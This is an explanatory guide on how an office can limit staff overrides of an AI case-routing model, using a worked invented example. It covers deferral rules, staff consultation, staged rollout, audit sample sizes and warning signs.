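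## Choosing limits on overrides and introducing them in stages

Where the law leaves the choice open, an office can limit staff overrides without removing them entirely. The right limit depends mainly on what information staff have that the model lacks, which mistakes do the most harm and how quickly someone can undo them.

### Seven limits and when they suit

Asking for a written reason is the mildest limit. It suits an office that suspects its staff have private information that it has never recorded. At two minutes each, reasons for the invented office's 800 monthly overrides would take about 27 hours, or €1,070. The larger cost would come from good overrides that staff no longer bothered to make. An override gains €95 on average, so losing one in ten at random would cost €7,600 a month. The form should therefore accept a reason of only a few words.

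A cap on overrides suits repetitive work in which both kinds of mistake are about equally serious and staff can compare cases before choosing, as the vending-machine workers studied by Zhao and colleagues could. It is a poor fit for emergencies, because a clerk who has used up the month's overrides cannot override the system for the next tenant with a burst pipe.

Approval by a second person suits rare, expensive decisions that can wait, but it works only if that person has time to think. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, point out that an overloaded superior approves poor proposals for lack of time to examine them. Spending five minutes on each of the 800 monthly changes would take a supervisor 67 hours a month. If approval becomes routine, it provides no oversight, as Faas and colleagues note in their study of tutors.

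One-way overrides suit work in which one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other and the permitted change is easy to undo. The office has to choose the direction based on who would be harmed by each kind of mistake. In Sweden, caseworkers could freely refuse a coaching place but not grant one, so their overrides did little for job seekers whom the tool had wrongly rejected.

An office with enough cases to measure each person's results can reserve the right to override for staff with a good record. It should rank them by how much their changes save rather than how often they are right. New clerks need shadow decisions to build a record. A clerk without the right to override may be the one who takes a neighbour's call about a case, so every clerk needs a quick way to pass cases to someone who has it.

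With model deferral, the model passes certain cases to staff and routes the rest itself. This suits high-volume work where people do better than the model on recognisable kinds of case.

Removing human override entirely and offering a fast appeal suits routing decisions where mistakes are numerous but minor and reversible, such as sending tickets about broken printers to the wrong desk. Appeals have to be resolved before the mistake causes harm. Staff should be able to appeal on a customer's behalf. Otherwise, a clerk who knows about a burst pipe will have to wait for the tenant to complain.

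| Limit | Private information | Cost of error | Reversibility | Volume | If the law requires a working override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | Likely, but unrecorded | Any | Any | Low or moderate | Allowed, if writing it does not delay urgent changes |
| Cap | Some, and staff can tell strong hunches from weak ones | Similar in both directions | Easy to correct later | High | Hard to defend for the people who oversee the system |
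| Second-person approval | Open to dispute | High | Hard to undo, but able to wait | Low | Allowed, if approval comes in time |
| One direction only | Mostly about one kind of mistake | Much higher in one direction | Permitted change is easy to undo | Any | Somebody must still be able to make the opposite change |
| Staff with a good record | Concentrated in some staff | Moderate | Fairly easy to undo | High | Allowed, if those staff can reach every case in time |
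| Model deferral | Found in recognisable kinds of case | Any, if the model weighs it | Fairly easy to undo | High | Somebody must be able to change the cases the model keeps |
| Removal with fast appeal | Little | Low | Easy to undo | High | Not allowed |

An office should start with the last column, since a legal duty can rule out an option regardless of the other columns. It can then combine several limits, for example by letting all staff change routes in one direction and requiring approval for changes in the other.

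*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a more formal procedure, developed at the research lab of the bank Santander. First, the expected net benefit of automating a role must be at least 15 percent. The role must then score below 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each of four risks: losing undocumented knowledge, losing back-up when systems fail, exposure to regulation and damage to public trust. In the paper's example, a loan-approval role in the United Kingdom scores 0.85 for exposure to regulation, so AI may do the work only under human supervision.

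The lab chose the thresholds and weights by internal discussion and applied them to stylised roles, so nobody yet knows whether the scores predict which changes go wrong. The procedure also gives one verdict for a whole role, which is too coarse for an office whose staff do well in one direction and badly in the other. But two of its features are worth copying. It estimates what it would take to restore human oversight before anyone removes it, and it requires a review of automated roles every quarter.

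### What the invented office should choose

The invented office gains €78,500 a month when staff move cases into the urgent queue and loses €2,500 a month when they move cases out of it. The office should let every clerk move cases into the urgent queue without a cap or prior approval. About 32 percent of the cases moved in are urgent, and a move is financially worthwhile if the chance that the case is urgent is above one in eleven.

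The argument for restricting the other changes is weaker. Each month they prevent 150 needless referrals and misroute 20 urgent cases. They lose money if a referral costs €50 but would break even at about €67, and a crowded specialist queue could easily push the cost above that. So the office should still allow these changes but have the specialist make them, since the specialist has to open the cases anyway and can return those that are not urgent.

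Clerks could then stop reading cases that the model has marked urgent. If there were 2,000 of these a month, the office would save 33 hours, or about €1,300.

This choice can lower costs while raising the number of errors. If the specialist returned none of the 170 cases that clerks now move out, misrouted cases would rise from 1,100 to 1,230 a month, with 150 more needless referrals and 20 fewer misplaced urgent cases. The office would save €2,500, but a manager who watched only the error rate would probably reverse the change.

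If the office handled benefit claims and its model counted as high-risk under the AI Act, a supervisor would also need the power to move any case in either direction.

### Why people without authority may stop finding things out

People have less reason to investigate a decision if they lack the authority to make it. Aghion and Tirole explain this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager may have the right to overrule a subordinate but know too little to use it. If the subordinate holds the formal right instead, the manager can no longer overrule them, so the subordinate has more to gain from investigating. But the manager then has to accept some decisions that suit the subordinate better than the organisation.

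In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) apply the idea to a person working with an AI. The organisation first decides whether the person or the AI has the final say. The person then decides how much effort to put into finding the best option. Whichever lacks the final say passes on its findings, and the other chooses.

Let *E* be the chance that the AI finds the best option for the organisation, and *e* the chance that the person finds out what the options are worth, which rises with effort. People may prefer a different option from the organisation's. Let β, between 0 and 1, be how much the organisation's favourite is worth to the person compared with their own. If the cost of effort is *e*²/2, so that each further step is harder than the last, the person chooses:

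- *e* = 1 − β*E* with the final say
- *e* = 1 − *E* when the AI has the final say

A person who has the final say but finds out nothing can still use the AI's choice, so a good AI makes the person's effort less worthwhile. When the AI has the final say, the person's findings count only if the AI has found nothing, which makes effort even less worthwhile. If *E* is 0.6 and β is 0.5, giving the AI the final say lowers the person's chance of finding something out from 70 percent to 40 percent.

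Whether the organisation should accept that loss depends on how closely its aims match the person's. If the person's favourite option is worth 90 percent as much to the organisation as its own favourite, the organisation gets 81 percent of the best possible value by letting the person decide and 74 percent by letting the AI decide. If the person's favourite is worth only 70 percent as much, the organisation gets 67 percent with the person deciding and 71 percent with the AI, so the AI should decide.

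Athey and colleagues also show that an organisation can gain from using a less reliable AI, because people then try harder. This would not be worthwhile for a repairs office, where each urgent case that both the model and the clerks missed would cost €500. The office can encourage effort more cheaply by hiding the model's choice until the clerk has made one.

The theory fits routing imperfectly. It assumes that the AI can detect when it has found nothing, but a routing model returns a queue for every case, including those it gets wrong. In the theory, even when the AI has the final say, the organisation uses the person's findings if the AI has none. A full ban on overrides is stricter because nobody uses the clerk's findings, so by the same reasoning clerks would make no effort to find anything.

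The formulas also give the same effort in both cases when β is 1. This means that a clerk who wants only what the office wants loses no motivation when the AI takes over the final say, provided the office still listens when the AI is stuck. Many clerks are probably close to this, because they want the tenant to get the right repair. Some private information also takes no effort to obtain. The clerk learned about the burst pipe by answering the phone, and clerks will still get such calls after a ban on overrides. The theory is more worrying for the car-parts buyers, who had to seek out their suppliers.

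There is little evidence on the size of the effect. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on people working with AI and similar technology and found only 14 that dealt with who holds the authority to decide. The closest measurement comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), in which people online judged whether statements were true. Participants made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, but this made their own judgement only slightly less precise. They still had the final say in those cases, so the experiment does not show what happens when people lose it.

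Authority also affects what information people share. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates may withhold information from a manager who has the final say and wants something different. When the two want much the same thing, keeping the final say with the manager can instead encourage subordinates to speak up. An office should therefore ask whether staff trust it with what they know before it removes overrides.

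### Letting the model hand cases to staff

Computer scientists call model deferral "learning to defer". In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) give the standard rule, which is to hand a case to a person if that person is at least as likely as the model to be right. Under this rule, a case that is difficult for the model stays with the model if it is even harder for the person.

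Learning the rule requires past cases that record both the correct answer and the person's answer. The model treats "hand over" as one more possible destination. Training rewards it for choosing the correct queue and for handing over cases that the person got right. In the invented office, shadow decisions would be better training data than the ordinary log, which does not record independent judgements.

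The standard rule counts all mistakes equally, so the office would have to adapt it. Suppose a clerk who rings the tenant recognises 90 percent of urgent cases and wrongly refers 10 percent of the others. The call takes five minutes, which costs €3.33. The table compares the expected cost of leaving a report to the model with that of giving it to the clerk.

| Chance that the report is urgent | Model's cheaper route | Cost if the model decides | Cost if the clerk decides |
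|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Standard | €5.00 | €8.78 |
| 20 percent | Specialist | €40.00 | €17.33 |
| 60 percent | Specialist | €20.00 | €35.33 |

On these figures, the model should hand a report to the clerk when the chance that it is urgent is between about 2 and 44 percent. The standard rule would also hand over the report in the last row, because the clerk is right 90 percent of the time and the model only 60 percent. But the clerk would sometimes leave an urgent case in the standard queue, and it is cheaper to send the specialist straight away.

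Deferral fails most clearly when a clerk has relevant information that the model lacks. The damp-patch report looks routine, so the model might give it a 1 percent chance of being urgent and route it without deferring to a clerk. The clerk who knows about the burst pipe would never see it. The model cannot infer from clerks' average performance on reports about damp that one of them has just taken a relevant call.

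Letting people choose the cases has a similar weakness. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies people who choose which cases to delegate to an AI. People seldom know every relevant factor, so they sort cases into rough categories. An office could use both methods, with the model handing doubtful reports to clerks and clerks free to claim any others they know something about.

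A person's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83 percent of healthy patients in the early morning but 72 percent in the late morning. A deferral system that assumes constant accuracy will keep sending cases to someone who is tiring. Their system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and sends them fewer cases when their performance drops. It was more accurate than standard deferral in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, all with simulated experts.

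Such a system needs quick feedback. It learns whether the person was right only on the cases it handed over, and only after somebody has checked the answers. A plumber's findings that reach the office a week later cannot show that a clerk is tired this afternoon. A simple limit on how many deferred cases a clerk receives per shift might work better. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for workload directly by assuming that people improve as they warm up and get worse as cases accumulate, so each case handed over affects how well the person does on the next.

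People's effort may also change with the AI's accuracy. *Who Should Do What?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, models this effect. If clerks make less effort as the model improves, their past performance will overstate how well they will handle the cases the model sends them. The paper tests this idea with mathematics and numerical experiments rather than with staff.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple form of deferral in an experiment with people. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. The best arrangement let the AI decide those cases and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases barely improved accuracy, so a routing office could hide the estimate on deferred cases and collect independent judgements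 with little loss of accuracy.

When participants had to make every decision themselves, they benefited from seeing the AI's estimate. A signal with only three levels, such as red, yellow and green, worked about as well as an exact probability. These results are useful for offices that cannot legally automate the decision.

The value of deferral can nearly disappear as models improve. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement would still give people some cases, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Participants were checking public facts, a task on which a better model can match people. But even a better model would lack information that nobody recorded, such as what was said in a phone call.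 An office should therefore repeat the comparison whenever it changes its model, and expect deferral to stay useful longest where staff have their own sources.

### Consulting staff before choosing

Staff know which of their overrides rest on private information and which are habits. They also know how they would get around a ban. An office can use this knowledge to choose the limit only if it consults them first.

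The best direct evidence on consultation comes from an OECD paper, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), which reports a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The researchers simulated an algorithmic management system and varied its design in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in German firms, then discussed how the system should work. They agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs.

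Aloisi and De Stefano say the experiment found that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. That goes further than *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, which reports what participants thought the agreed design would do. Nobody ran that design in a working factory, and the paper calls for studies with more participants, sectors and countries. The result may also depend on works councils, which many offices do not have. The experiment is a good reason to expect that staff and managers can agree on a design, but a weaker reason to expect higher output.

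Consultation is already common but often comes too late. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports, from a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, that almost two-thirds of firms consult workers or their representatives about algorithmic management tools. In British call centres, Pannini and Benassi found that employers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the AI, and gave them little say over its use in pay or discipline.

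The invented office could ask each of its 20 clerks to bring five recent overrides to a meeting and explain what the model had missed. If 30 of the 100 examples involved phone calls, the office might connect the telephone log to the model before restricting overrides. It should also promise in writing not to use shadow decisions to discipline clerks, because those who fear a bad mark will try to guess the model's answer.

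### The rollout in order

1. Consult staff while the choice of limit is still open. Ask the specialists and the complaints desk as well as the clerks, because they will receive any work that moves.
2. Record a baseline for at least two months. It should cover overrides in each direction and how they turned out, hours at every desk, returned cases, complaints, edits to descriptions and the misrouting rate in an independent check.
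3. Keep a comparison group. The invented office could leave a random tenth of its cases, 1,000 a month, under the old rule. If winter weather then brings more leaks, both groups will show it, and the office will not blame the new limit.
4. Start with reversible cases, such as dripping taps and broken light fittings that pose no danger. Leave out anything that suggests gas, flooding or exposed wiring until the office has results from the easier cases.
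5. Run shadow decisions on the cases that staff may no longer change. Besides keeping clerks in practice, they show what the forbidden overrides would have achieved. Suppose clerks would have moved 17 cases out of the urgent queue, and 16 of them were indeed routine. Those moves would have saved €800 and cost €500, so the restriction is costing the office €300. If only 15 were routine, the restriction would be saving it €250.
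6. Apply stop rules that the office wrote before the change began. They should state the result that triggers a stop, who acts on it and how soon.
7. Keep a working way back. The old permissions should stay in the software, and the office should practise restoring them. It should not cut posts until the trial has ended, because it cannot restore human checking without the people who did it.

If clerks know which cases are in the comparison group, where they can still change routes freely, they may give those cases more attention and make the old rule look better than it was. Assigning whole teams to one rule or the other avoids this, but 20 clerks make too few teams for a reliable comparison. The office could instead let clerks enter their preferred route for every case and have the software apply it only where the rule for that case allows. Zalando tested blocked discounts in a similar way,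 though it did not tell its managers. An office that has consulted its staff should tell them that a trial is under way, even if it does not show them which rule applies to each case.

A stop rule should treat a serious accident differently from a gradual rise in errors. If even one flat floods because staff were forbidden to override the system, the office should suspend the limit for that type of case the same day. For smaller mistakes, the office has to wait until it has checked enough cases to tell a real rise from chance. It also needs a rule for what to do if the trial succeeds, such as extending the limit to another type of case after three months in which costs per case are no higher than in the comparison group. Otherwise the trial can become permanent policy without anyone deciding that it should.

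### How many cases to audit

The invented office knows that its model alone misroutes 10 percent of cases. Once staff correct fewer cases, the office needs to notice if that rate rises, perhaps because the landlord has taken over a new building. Suppose a rise to 13 percent, or 300 more misrouted cases a month, is large enough to matter.

The office has to accept two risks. It might raise a false alarm when the rate is still 10 percent, and it sets this risk at 5 percent. It might also miss a real rise to 13 percent, and it sets this risk at 20 percent. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power. The number of cases needed is:

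*n* = [ (*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ]²

Here *p*₀ is the usual rate, 0.10, and *p*₁ is the rate the office wants to detect, 0.13. The values *z*₁ = 1.645 and *z*₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two risks. The calculation is:

*n* = [ (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.336) ÷ 0.03 ]² ≈ 670

The office therefore needs to audit about 670 randomly chosen cases, which takes about 112 hours at ten minutes per case. It would expect 67 misrouted cases at the usual rate and 87 at the higher one, and it should raise the alarm at 80 or more.

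A checker should decide on the right queue for each case without seeing what the model or the clerk chose. The checker should also record where the case finally went, so the office can see what its overrides achieved as well as how the model performed.

The figure of 670 cases applies only if the office already knows the usual rate. If it instead compares a restricted group with a comparison group, it has to estimate both rates and needs about 1,400 cases in each group. That takes about six weeks if the comparison group gets 1,000 cases a month. Smaller increases require far more cases, and detecting a rise from 10 to 11 percent would take about 5,700 even if the usual rate is known.

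Misplaced urgent cases are rarer than other errors but cost more. If they made up 3 percent of all cases, a rise to 4 percent would cost the office €50,000 a month, and detecting the rise would take nearly 2,000 checks. The office can get an earlier warning by checking extra reports that mention water, gas or electricity. It should keep these extra checks separate from the random sample, since including them would distort the overall rate.

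Repeating the audit makes a false alarm more likely. An office that runs a fresh audit every month has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. An alarm should therefore lead to a second sample and a search for the cause, unless the checked cases include serious harm.

### Warning signs between audits

Staff and tenants often react to a new limit before the error rate changes. Each sign below gives the office something specific to check, though none proves that the limit is failing.

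| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More edits to descriptions before routing | Clerks are changing inputs to get the route they want | Keep the original text and compare both versions with what the repairer found |
| More returned cases | Specialists and repairers are correcting routes that clerks used to correct | Count returns and the time they take at every desk |
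| Fewer complaints, but no fewer errors in the audit | Tenants have given up | Ring tenants whose cases the audit found in the wrong queue |
| Nearly every request for approval succeeds within seconds | The second person is not reading the requests | Have somebody else review a sample of approved changes |
| The same reason appears again and again | Staff have found a phrase that nobody questions | Compare the reason with the case file |
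| Capped changes run out early, or many remain unused | The cap is too tight, or staff are saving changes for cases that never come | Look at shadow decisions made after the cap ran out |
| A jump in moves to the urgent queue | Staff are using the one change they still have to solve other problems | Check whether more than one in eleven of these cases is urgent |
| Shadow decisions almost always match the model | Staff are rushing, or can see the model's choice first | Time the decisions and test whether the choice is really hidden |

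Falling complaints are the easiest of these signs to mistake for success. Suppose tenants made 300 complaints a month about misrouted cases before the change and 150 afterwards, while the audit still finds 1,000 misrouted cases a month. Complaints have fallen from 30 to 15 per 100 errors. The complaints officer could ring 50 affected tenants and ask whether they noticed the delay, whether they tried to report it and what happened. If many say they waited on the phone and hung up, the office should fix the appeal route before it restricts more overrides.
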